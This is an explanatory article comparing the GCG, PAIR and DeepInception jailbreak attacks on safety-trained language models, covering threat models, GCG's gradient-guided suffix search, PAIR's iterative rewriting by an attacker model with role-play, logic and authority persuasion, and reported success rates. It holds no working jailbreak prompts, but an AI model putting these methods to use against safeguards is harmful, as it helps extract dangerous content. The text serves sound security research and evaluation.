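# GCG, PAIR and DeepInception: three jailbreak attacks compared as threat models for safety-trained language models

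## Jailbreaks, safety training and threat models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as one for malware or for instructions on hurting people. In 2023 three research groups published very different methods for producing jailbreaks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a mathematical search for a string of characters to add after a request. A few months later, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) described PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The simplest of the three, DeepInception, places the request inside several layers of fiction (Li, Zhou and colleagues,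 2023).

Each method assumes a different attacker. GCG requires someone who has a copy of a model, PAIR requires someone who can send it a few dozen messages, and DeepInception requires someone who can paste in a single prompt. Their success rates therefore measure different things, and comparing them requires some background on how these models work and how researchers describe an attacker.

### How a chat model writes an answer

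A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is thus a product with one factor per token:

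p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × p(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model itself has just written. The model will therefore probably decline after opening its answer with an apology and help after opening with cheerful agreement.

The user's message is only part of the prompt. The chat software puts a system prompt before it, with standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and adds markers that show whose turn it is. The user normally controls only the message, but the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate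 channels for instructions and data.

### What safety training adds

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of internet text. This pre-training gives the model general abilities, including some its developers don't want it to have. They then fine-tune the model. In Vassilev and colleagues' example pipeline, people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare alternative answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that uses examples or rewards to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

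Safety training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs, so that a harmful request makes the opening words of a refusal very likely. Refusal is a learned tendency, and its strength varies with the wording of the request. The model has no separate component that inspects the request and withholds the answer. The training also does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier, which is why Vassilev and colleagues treat curbed abilities as something an attacker may try to re-enable.

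Suppose a model that samples its answers at random refuses a certain request 999 times out of 1,000. Someone who makes the request 1,000 times, with each attempt independent of the others, has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting at least one answer. Ordinary testing can also miss failures much rarer than this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker has no reason to pick inputs at random.

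### The parts of a threat model

Whether that 63% counts as a failure depends on who might ask, how often, and for what. A threat model specifies this in advance by stating the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, budget and permitted inputs, and what the defender may do. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a security claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

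The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. Zou and colleagues used a strict goal, in which the model must output one exact string, and a looser one, in which any reasonable attempt to carry out the request counts. The looser goal needs a judge, meaning a rule, model or person that decides whether an answer is a successful jailbreak. Chao and colleagues define the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 or 0. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, gives its judge the original request instead of the attack prompt, because the attack may have changed the wording beyond recognition. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the attack obtains an answer that the judge counts as harmful. Some papers instead report a harmfulness score, which rates how harmful the answers are on a graded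 scale. Both can appear as percentages, but an average rating of 40% does not mean that 40% of the attacks worked.

An attacker with white-box access to the target model (the model under attack) can read its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output probabilities. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. A black-box attacker may also build a prompt on a freely downloadable model and try it on a closed one, and the attack is said to transfer if it works there.

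White-box tests are well regarded because the strongest attacker should give the most accurate measurement. Carlini and colleagues say that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers. For language models, this holds only if the white-box search finds something close to the worst input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the search usually fails to do this, and that human experts often find better attacks than optimisation does.

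The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters just as much. A static test uses attack prompts made before the defence was in place. An adaptive attack is revised with knowledge of the defence, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that only the threat model may restrict it. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in static tests and think researchers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is an old rule in cryptography, where the method is public and only a key, which must be easy to replace and hard to extract, stays secret. Not every defence paper makes this assumption. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a filter that rewrites prompts, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the filter, attackers who know that some filter exists, and attackers who know its exact rule. Its experiments use fixed prompts, so they directly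 test the filter against the first group, and the paper does not claim that the filter is robust against the last.

An attacker's budget may be a number of queries, a sum of money or an amount of computation. Researchers often measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which do not depend on the hardware. Threat models also differ in the inputs they allow. *DoubtProbe* (2026), another defence paper, covers text that a user types directly and leaves out images, poisoned training data and instructions hidden in retrieved documents. Xu and colleagues rule out prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

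A threat model should specify the defender's access as carefully as the attacker's. Xu and colleagues distinguish black-box defenders, who can filter or alter the model's inputs and outputs, from white-box defenders, who can also retrain the model or monitor its internal activity.

A harmless example shows how these choices interact. Suppose a publisher offers a chat assistant for a detective novel and has trained the model never to name the culprit. The assistant refuses when a reader asks once in plain words, so it passes if the threat model is one plain question through the website. With 1,000 attempts and the refusal rate from the earlier arithmetic, it will more likely than not fail. A reader who has the weights may be able to remove the refusal altogether with a little extra training. If the publisher adds a website filter that blocks any answer containing the culprit's name, the assistant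 passes even with 1,000 attempts. It fails again if the goal is to get any clear hint, because the filter would let through the culprit's profession.

The publisher trained only one model, but the verdict on it changed three times. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, says that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across different ones. This rule also applies to attackers. If the publisher promised only that the website would withstand a single question, a reader who retrains a downloaded copy has learned something useful but, by Carlini and colleagues' standard, has not disproved the promise.

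### Why images got a shared bound and text did not

Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers settled on a common threat model fairly early. The attacker slightly changes a correctly labelled picture so that the classifier mislabels it. No pixel value may move by more than a fixed amount ε, typically 8/255, which is eight steps on a colour scale from 0 to 255. A cat still looks like a cat after a change this small, so any new label is an error.

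Researchers did not think the bounded threat model described how real attackers behave. Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails within the bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Its main merit was that different groups could measure the same thing. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) credit the early agreement on this model with significant progress on robustness, though they think it also held back work on other threat models.

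Jailbreak research has no equivalent of the rule that an adversarial image must stay close to the original, and Rando and colleagues explain why. Whether an image classifier makes an error depends on the input. If an attacker turns a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog, the label "dog" is correct, so the attacker has to stay near the original. The developer of a language model wants no harmful answer to any prompt, so no prompt is too far from the original request to count as a jailbreak. Even "any prompt that yields harmful text" is a poor definition, because it includes asking a model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt. Small changes are also harder to define for text than for images, because a pixel can become very slightly brighter, but a word has no slightly different version, and swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

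The nearest thing to a pixel bound that anyone has proposed for text is a limit on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose has lower perplexity than gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues compute perplexity from counts of which token follows which in a large collection of text, and they accept a prompt only if every stretch of eight tokens stays below a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. This filter is part of their threat model, in which the attacker has white-box access but can send only one message and cannot remove the system prompt, alter the chat template or prefill the answer. They measure the attacker's computation in FLOPs.

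Limiting a prompt's perplexity makes attacks easier to compare, but unlike the pixel bound for images, it doesn't ensure that the correct answer stays the same. It only keeps the prompt looking like text, so it constrains attacks that rely on gibberish but barely constrains fluent ones.

### Handmade jailbreaks and the shared test sets

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. They told a model to play a character with no rules (the best-known persona was "Do Anything Now", or DAN), told it to begin its reply by agreeing, or put the request into a code or a less common language. Websites collected the prompts that worked, and Chao and colleagues later used ten popular templates from one such site as a human baseline for PAIR. Writing these prompts took patience and ingenuity, and Zou and colleagues found them brittle in practice. Automatic methods were meant to replace this labour with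 computation and to allow tests on hundreds of requests at a time.

Large-scale testing required standard lists of requests. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, which has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Li and colleagues count 520 behaviours in the version they used, including some repeats. JailbreakBench contains 100 behaviours, ten in each of ten categories such as disinformation and physical harm. HarmBench, from 2024, also supplies common implementations of many attacks, and Boreiko and colleagues judged it the most comprehensive existing benchmark in the number of models and attacks it covers. Two groups can use the same list and still differ in the judge, the budget and the defences in place.

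### The three attacks by access, unit, feedback and readability

The table describes each attack in its original form. Li and colleagues also built a variant of DeepInception, AutoInception, in which a second model generates follow-up questions from the target's answers.

| Attack | Access | Unit changed | Feedback from the target | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box for the search; the finished suffix may transfer to closed models | Tokens added after the request | Yes: gradients and output probabilities at every step | Usually gibberish |
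| PAIR | Black-box | Whole prompt | Yes: each answer and the judge's verdict on it | Ordinary prose |
| DeepInception | Black-box | Whole prompt | None: a fixed template | Ordinary prose, framed as fiction |

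## GCG: a suffix found by gradient search

Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023. The method leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a short string of tokens called the adversarial suffix. A program starts with an arbitrary suffix and replaces one token at a time, several hundred times, looking for replacements that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

Most of the techniques in GCG were several years old. Researchers were already using gradients to attack text classifiers in 2017, but Zou and colleagues cite attempts on chat models before GCG that produced no reliable attacks. They suspect this was partly because researchers kept habits from attacking classifiers. An attack on a classifier has to preserve the meaning of the text, because mislabelling nonsense is hardly a failure, whereas a jailbreak can add any nonsense that works.

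### The target is the first sentence of an answer

The assistant that refuses to name the culprit in a detective novel can serve as an example again. To attack it with GCG, someone would first write the opening of an answer that gives in, such as "Sure, here is the culprit's name". This target phrase stays the same throughout the search, as do the request, the system prompt and the chat markers. Only the suffix changes. The program tries to minimise a number called the loss:

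loss(suffix) = −log p(target phrase | request, suffix)

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token. The loss is about 6.9 for a phrase with a probability of one in a thousand, about 0.7 for one with even odds, and 0 for one the model is certain to produce.

GCG's target phrase begins with "Sure" and repeats the request. The attack leaves the rest of the answer to the model, which tends to continue as it began. Repeating the request ties the agreement to the right subject. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make it very likely. Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete answer but decided against it, because most requests have many acceptable answers and the one the attacker wrote might be unlikely for the model. A full answer also fits only one request, and they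 wanted a suffix that would work on many.

The loss is only a proxy for what the attacker wants, because a model can produce the target phrase and then refuse or write something useless. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) warns that even the suffix with the lowest loss may fail to jailbreak the model. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by trying the ten suffixes with the lowest loss on each request and counting the best result.

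### Why a program cannot simply follow the gradient

Someone attacking an image classifier can follow the gradient directly, changing each pixel slightly, but tokens can't be changed in such small steps. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary smoothly, and Zou and colleagues found it fairly trivial to build an attack by adjusting those numbers. But the adjusted numbers usually don't match any token in the vocabulary, so they can't be typed into public chat services, which accept only text.

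The program therefore has to choose among whole tokens, and there are far too many combinations to try. Llama-2, one of the models in the original experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^90 different suffixes of 20 tokens. Even trying only the suffixes that differ from the current one in a single token would take about 640,000 runs of the model at every step, one to measure the loss of each suffix.

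Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient anyway. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, where the current symbol's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. No text corresponds to a vector that is mostly "d" and slightly "P", but the mathematics of the model works just as well for such a vector, so the gradient g has a value for every symbol. The estimated effect of replacing symbol a with symbol b is

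change in loss ≈ g_b − g_a.

One forward pass to run the model on the text and one backward pass to compute the gradient give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the estimates to fool a classifier that sorted news stories by topic. In a story about the Soweto township's hundredth birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence in the new label.

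HotFlip chooses replacements using gradient estimates alone. A later method, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), also tests candidates by running the model. It was designed to study what language models had learned in pre-training, not to attack them. It turns tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions and adds a few "trigger" tokens, the same ones for every question, to draw out the right answer. At each step, it picks one trigger position, uses the gradient to shortlist tokens for it, runs the model with each of them, and keeps the best.

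The resulting prompts worked better than sensible ones. With one of them, the language model RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt the researchers had written by hand. The best trigger was a jumble of words no person would have thought of. Three years before GCG, this showed that gibberish could steer a language model, though only to fill in a blank correctly.

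### One step of the search

GCG follows AutoPrompt's procedure, except that it considers replacements at every position in the suffix at once. Each step begins with a backward pass and a shortlist of promising tokens for each position, 256 in the original experiments. A 20-token suffix thus has 5,120 shortlisted replacements. The program draws 512 of these at random, applies each one separately to the current suffix, and runs the model on every resulting suffix to compute its exact loss. In the published algorithm, the suffix with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step, even when its loss is higher than that of the suffix it replaces.

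In the method's name, "greedy" means the program takes the best available replacement without planning ahead, and "coordinate" means it changes one position at a time.

A toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens ("sure", "tea", "no", "lamp" and "moon") shows why the exact check matters. A user asks for "tea", the model usually answers "no", and the target phrase is "sure tea". The two-token suffix is currently "lamp lamp", which gives the target phrase a loss of 4.0, or a probability of 1.8%. Suppose the program shortlists two replacements for each position and then draws three of the four to test.

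| Replacement | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss | Exact probability of "sure tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "lamp" → "sure" | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.0% |
| First "lamp" → "moon" | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.1% |
| Second "lamp" → "tea" | 3.1 | 2.9 | 5.5% |
| Second "lamp" → "sure" | 3.6 | not drawn | – |

The replacement with the best estimate, "sure" in the first position, would nearly halve the probability of the target phrase. A program that relied on the gradient alone would choose it anyway. AutoPrompt, if it were working on the first position, would test the replacements there and choose "moon" instead. GCG also tests a replacement in the second position, finds that "tea" is better still, and continues from "lamp tea". It then has to compute a new gradient, because changing one token alters the effect of changing the other.

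The estimates go wrong because the gradient describes the slope at the current token's embedding, and another token's embedding may be far away, where that slope no longer predicts the loss well. In *Faster-GCG*, Li and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens with the ranking by actual loss. Agreement was 0.044, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 means none. It rose to 0.285 when they penalised tokens whose embeddings lay far from the current token's, as one would expect if distance is the problem.

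That figure covers only tokens that were already on the shortlist, so it doesn't show that the gradient is useless. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding inputs that activate particular features inside a language model, includes a test on tokens drawn from the entire vocabulary. Tokens with good estimates lowered the loss more often than tokens with bad ones. The estimates were also consistently biased against some tokens that would have helped, mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient can therefore rule out much of the vocabulary with little computation, but it also discards some good candidates and gives very little information about which of the remaining tokens is best.

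*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that skips the backward pass. Instead, a small trained predictor estimates the gradient from the model's internal activations. The method still evaluates candidate suffixes exactly, as standard GCG does.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix made for one request may not work on another, and running a new search for every request takes a lot of computation. Zou and colleagues therefore also looked for universal suffixes, which work on requests not used in the search. The algorithm is nearly the same, but it now trains on several requests, each with its own target phrase. The program adds up the gradients from all the requests to shortlist replacements, then adds up the losses to choose the best one. It caps the size of each gradient so that no single request dominates the shortlist.

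The program starts with one request, searches until the suffix works on it, and only then adds the next. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for all the requests from the start.

The same sum can include several models if they divide text into the same tokens. The researchers used this to make suffixes intended to transfer to models they had no copy of. AutoPrompt also used the same trigger tokens for every input, but its inputs were all examples of one task, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. A universal suffix has to work for requests with nothing in common except that the model would normally refuse them.

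### Results on two open models

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on answers from ChatGPT. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat had much more safety training. Every search optimized a 20-token suffix for 500 steps, and AutoPrompt and GCG made the same number of exact evaluations per step.

The tests used both halves of AdvBench, the exact strings and the behaviours. For the strings, the 20 tokens made up the whole user message. For the behaviours, people sometimes had to judge whether the model had complied. In the first two rows of the table, the researchers ran a separate search for each of 100 strings or behaviours. In the last row, they fitted one suffix per model to 25 behaviours and tried it on 100 others.

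| Test | GCG on Vicuna | AutoPrompt on Vicuna | GCG on Llama-2 | AutoPrompt on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings, one search each | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Behaviours, one search each | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix, 100 new behaviours | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

GCG and AutoPrompt do about equally well on the Vicuna behaviours, and both succeed almost every time. This reflects how easy Vicuna is to attack more than how good the methods are. The 11-point gap on individual Llama-2 behaviours is also only modest evidence that searching all positions helps. With 100 behaviours, the gap is about one and a half times its standard error if the two sets of outcomes are independent. The exact strings give much better evidence. They are a harder goal, each had its own search, and GCG succeeded on 57 of them while AutoPrompt succeeded on 3.

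Two older methods, PEZ and GBDA, search in a continuous space and convert the result back into tokens. Neither got either model to output an exact target string, and their highest success rate on individual behaviours was 11%.

The most surprising number in the table is the 84% on Llama-2, where one suffix worked on a larger share of new behaviours than separate searches did on the behaviours they targeted. A search with a single request may produce a suffix that elicits that request's target phrase and little else, while a suffix that works across 25 requests must encourage agreement more generally. Starting with one request and adding the others gradually may also have helped. The experiments don't separate these explanations, and the two results come from different sets of behaviours.

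The universal result also comes from a single suffix for each model. Testing it on 100 behaviours gives a good estimate of how well that suffix works, but not of how often a new search would find one as good. The 98% and 84% success rates on those 100 behaviours are fairer figures than the 100% for Vicuna and 88% for Llama-2 in the paper's overview, which were measured on the 25 behaviours the researchers used to fit the suffix.

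### What the attacker needs

The search requires white-box access because the attacker has to run the model on their own hardware to get the gradients and exact probabilities. The suffix can be any text and usually looks like gibberish, which makes it easy for a filter to spot. Zou and colleagues did notice some near-English fragments in their suffixes, including one that resembled an instruction about how to begin the reply. The search produced these fragments even though the loss doesn't reward readable text.

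A search also takes a lot of computation, running the model 256,000 times (512 evaluations in each of 500 steps). In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that this is five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers need. They proposed a threat model that limits how many times the attacker may run the model. Limiting visible changes, as is done for images, would achieve little because nobody inspects the messages that people send to a chatbot.

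An attacker who can retrain the model doesn't need a suffix, so GCG makes more sense against somebody else's copy. If the detective-novel publisher built its website on a freely downloadable model, a reader could search for a suffix at home and paste it into the website, whose model they can't retrain. An attacker might also hope that a suffix made on an open model will transfer to a closed one. Developers can also run GCG on their own models to look for weaknesses before anyone else does.

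The search also has uses outside security. *ADAPT* applies a related method to study features inside a model, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) draws on GCG in work on steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. These uses are close to what Shin and colleagues intended for AutoPrompt.

### Successors, and how far to trust the search

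GCG had more than 30 descendants by the count in *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms. Many use the gradient better, for example by smoothing it over several steps or discounting its estimates for distant tokens. Some save computing by screening candidates with a smaller model or skipping suffixes they have already tested (GCG spends about 6% of its evaluations on repeats, according to Li and colleagues). Others replace the fixed opening phrase with a different goal, such as a high score from a judge. With a few such changes, *Faster-GCG* roughly matched the original on Llama-2 with an eighth of the evaluations.

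In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) added randomness to GCG's search so that it could escape dead ends. The model then avoided stock refusal phrases somewhat more often, but the share of answers that GPT-4o judged harmful barely changed.

*Claudini* also casts doubt on how much the new ideas contributed. It compares 33 methods, old and new, on five models with the same computing budget. The task was to make a model output ten random tokens, which tests the search without anything specific to harmful requests. GCG came eighth, with an average loss of 4.43, less than half of AutoPrompt's 9.24. The best successor reached 3.23, but tuning GCG's settings, such as the size of the shortlist, lowered its loss to 3.26. A paper that compares a carefully tuned new method with GCG's default settings can therefore show a large improvement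 even if its underlying idea is no better.

Tuning also helped some of the successors and brought the best of them down to 2.51. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent that wrote and tested its own variants, reached 1.85, mostly by recombining parts of published methods. The resulting algorithms also beat the existing ones in tests on models with protections against attack. Earlier measurements with GCG had thus understated what an attacker with access to the weights could achieve.

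A suffix that works proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed GCG search may mean either that the model is robust or only that the search was too short, badly tuned or aimed at the wrong phrase. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG with about 8% of the original number of evaluations, it succeeded on 4.0% of requests to a model with 20 billion parameters. They had better results on two much smaller models and suggest that larger models are harder to attack this way. But the three models came from different developers and had different training, so size is only one possible cause, and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

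Experts' opinion of gradient attacks on language models has stayed low. Jain and colleagues called the available search methods weak in 2023. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues say gradient attacks are "still unreliable", slow and expensive, and need extensive tuning. They generally recommend attacks that work on ordinary text. Their judgement carries some weight because Nasr and Carlini also co-wrote the GCG paper. Yet in the same study, a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against a defence that adds protective text to the prompt. Defenders therefore can't ignore gradient attacks, which can defeat a particular defence even if they are unreliable in general.

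GCG was not originally designed for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. An attacker has to decide whether to target the first words of the reasoning or the first words of the answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) presents a way to train models to reason about whether a request is safe. It reports that GCG could disrupt the reasoning when targeted at it, but the final answer sometimes had little connection with the disrupted reasoning and was safer than that reasoning would suggest.

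## PAIR: a second model that rewrites the request

Chao and colleagues published PAIR in October 2023, three months after GCG. People writing jailbreaks by hand would try a prompt, read the refusal and reword the prompt. PAIR automates this with a second language model that has access only to the target model's answers. The results below come from the July 2024 revision of the paper.

### One round of the search

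Before the search starts, the attacker model receives instructions that state the request, explain the task and recommend a kind of persuasion, with a few examples. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a complete prompt.
2. The program sends this prompt to the target model, which answers.
3. A judge reads the prompt and the answer and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
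4. After a 1, the search stops. After a 0, the program adds the prompt, the answer and the verdict to the attacker model's conversation, and the next round begins.

With every new prompt, the attacker model writes a short comment on how the last attempt went and what to change. Language models often do better on a task when they reason in writing first, and the comments let researchers follow the search.

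The attacker model sees the whole history, but the target sees only the newest prompt. Earlier refusals therefore can't make the target more cautious, but the attacker model also can't lead up to the request over several messages.

Suppose the goal is to make the detective-novel assistant name the culprit. The attacker model might first write a prompt that casts the assistant as the book's editor at a meeting about the last chapter. The assistant responds in character but refuses to reveal the culprit. The attacker model then writes a comment that an editor has no reason to reveal the secret, and a new prompt in which the editor briefs a translator who needs to know it.

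PAIR's judge gives both a flat refusal and a near miss a score of 0, so the attacker model has to infer any progress from the target model's answer. GCG, by contrast, computes an exact loss for every suffix it tests, even when the target model still refuses.

### Thirty streams of three rounds

A stream is one sequence of rounds. PAIR runs N streams in parallel, each for at most K rounds, so it sends the target at most N × K prompts. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of three rounds, or at most 90 queries per request. Adding streams widens the search, because the attacker model samples its words at random and each stream starts with a different prompt. Adding rounds lets the attacker model revise each stream's prompt more times, using only that stream's history.

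The researchers wrote three versions of the attacker model's instructions, each based on a different kind of persuasion, and divided the streams among them. Role-play puts the target into an invented scene. Logical appeal gives reasons to answer, for example that a reader who has finished the novel can't have it spoiled. Authority endorsement cites an expert or institution, such as a librarians' association that recommends plot summaries. The categories come from earlier research by Yi Zeng and colleagues on persuading language models.

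### Results on seven models

The main test used the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench. The attacker model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with little safety training. The judge was Llama Guard, an open classifier whose accuracy a later section examines. The last column of the table shows the human baseline, which is the average success rate of ten popular handmade templates.

| Target model | PAIR's success rate | Average queries per success | Handmade templates |
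|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | – | 0% |

PAIR succeeded on about half the requests or more for four of the models and almost never for the other three. Chao and colleagues attribute the low scores to the extensive safety training of Llama-2 and the Claude models. They add that different instructions or settings might work better against these models, so the low scores describe PAIR's defaults, not the best an attacker could do. With 100 requests, the 0% for Claude-2 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In a separate test with Vicuna as the attacker model, PAIR succeeded against Claude-2 on three of 50 AdvBench requests.

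The comparison with handmade templates favours PAIR in one respect, because the template column averages the results of single templates, while PAIR could try up to 90 prompts on each request. However, the templates had an advantage too, since the researchers picked ones that were already popular.

The query counts can also mislead, because they leave out failed searches. Against GPT-4, the 48 successes took an average of 23.7 queries each, but the 52 failures used up to 90 each. Including failures, an attacker would need up to about 120 queries for every request that worked. That is still far fewer than GCG's 256,000 evaluations per search.

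### How much the refinement contributes

PAIR is named after its refinement step, but refinement plays no part in a first-round success, because the attacker model hasn't seen an answer yet. When Chao and colleagues ran streams of up to twelve rounds against Vicuna, most successes came in the first or second round, and later rounds added fewer and fewer. Beyond 50 rounds, results got worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. They therefore chose to run many short streams.

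These counts probably make refinement look less useful than it is. Easy requests drop out as soon as a prompt works, which leaves the hard ones for later rounds. Success would therefore become rarer even if each refusal helped the attacker model write a much better prompt. A fairer test compares refinement with the same number of fresh attempts.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) provide data for this comparison in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They ran PAIR with a single stream, so every query after the first was a refinement. The attacker model was Llama-3.1-8B, the targets were two other small open models, and the requests were 100 HarmBench behaviours.

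| Kind of persuasion | Mistral-7B, 1 round | Mistral-7B, 3 rounds | Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | Qwen3-0.6B, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 53% | 28% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 55% | 31% | 64% |
| Authority | 24% | 69% | 35% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 88% | 66% | 93% |

Trying each of the three kinds of persuasion once takes three queries, and on Mistral-7B at least one of those queries worked for 48% of requests. Using all three queries to refine a single kind worked for 53% to 69%. On Qwen3-0.6B, trying each kind once worked for 66% of requests and refining a single kind worked for 61% to 75%, so refinement showed no clear gain.

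Repetition alone is also unlikely to explain the Mistral-7B results. If one authority prompt works on 24% of requests, three independent tries would work on at most 1 − 0.76³, or 56%, and on fewer if some requests are harder than others. Refinement worked on 69%. Role-play and logical appeal also exceeded their limits, calculated the same way, by 6 and 12 points. On Qwen3-0.6B, all three results were within about three points of the limit. Each figure has a margin of error of several points, so this is modest evidence that refinement helped against Mistral-7B, and it doesn't settle whether refinement helped against Qwen3-0.6B.

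The two studies disagree about which kind of persuasion works best. In Chao and colleagues' test, role-play alone found 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna, and authority was usually the weakest. In the newer test, authority worked best on both targets. The attacker models, targets and requests all differed, so neither ranking is likely to hold generally. Maple and colleagues emphasize how little the three kinds overlap. After three rounds on Mistral-7B, the best kind alone succeeded on 69% of the requests, and all three together succeeded on 88%. Part of that gain comes from making three times as many queries.

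The judge's verdict seems to contribute little to refinement. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and varied the judge. Better judges were better at picking out the most harmful result afterwards, but changing the judge hardly affected how often at least one of the 25 prompts for a request succeeded. If refinement helps, most of the useful information probably comes from the target's answers.

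PAIR's success also depends partly on its human-written instructions. Removing the example prompts lowered success against Vicuna from 93% to 76%, while removing the attacker model's written comments lowered it only to 87%. The second drop could be chance, since PAIR's default version scored 88% in the main test and 93% in this one.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared a simplified PAIR with an attack that uses no feedback and picks one of eight known jailbreak templates at random for each attempt. Both attacks had ten attempts per request, and PAIR's attacker model had only 7 billion parameters. Across nine open models, PAIR did clearly better on three, the random templates did clearly better on another three, and the two were about level on the rest. On one version of Tulu 3, the templates succeeded 90% of the time and PAIR 79%. With a small attacker model,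 PAIR's feedback-based rewriting may therefore have no advantage over a short list of known templates.

A more capable attacker model benefits more from feedback. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an internal OpenAI model a fixed number of queries to make another model break its standing instructions. Refining one attack step by step succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Mixtral had gained little from long streams in Chao and colleagues' tests. The value of refinement may therefore depend mainly on the attacker model, although the two experiments also differed in their targets and tasks.

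### An ordinary user with a second model

In PAIR's threat model, the attacker is an ordinary user of a chat service who also has a second language model. The user has black-box access to the target and doesn't need to know about its training or system prompt. The second model can be an open one or one offered through a paid service, as long as it will rewrite the request. Chao and colleagues ran everything through public interfaces, and each success against Vicuna cost a few cents.

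This group is much larger than the one that could run GCG. But each search produces a prompt for one request, so a user who wants ten answers has to run ten searches.

PAIR users are also easier to detect than GCG users. The company behind the target model sees at most GCG's finished suffix, but a PAIR search can send it dozens of rewordings of one forbidden request within minutes. The original tests treat each prompt separately, and nobody counts refusals or suspends the account. A real service could do both, so the published success rates apply to the model but not necessarily to the whole service around it.

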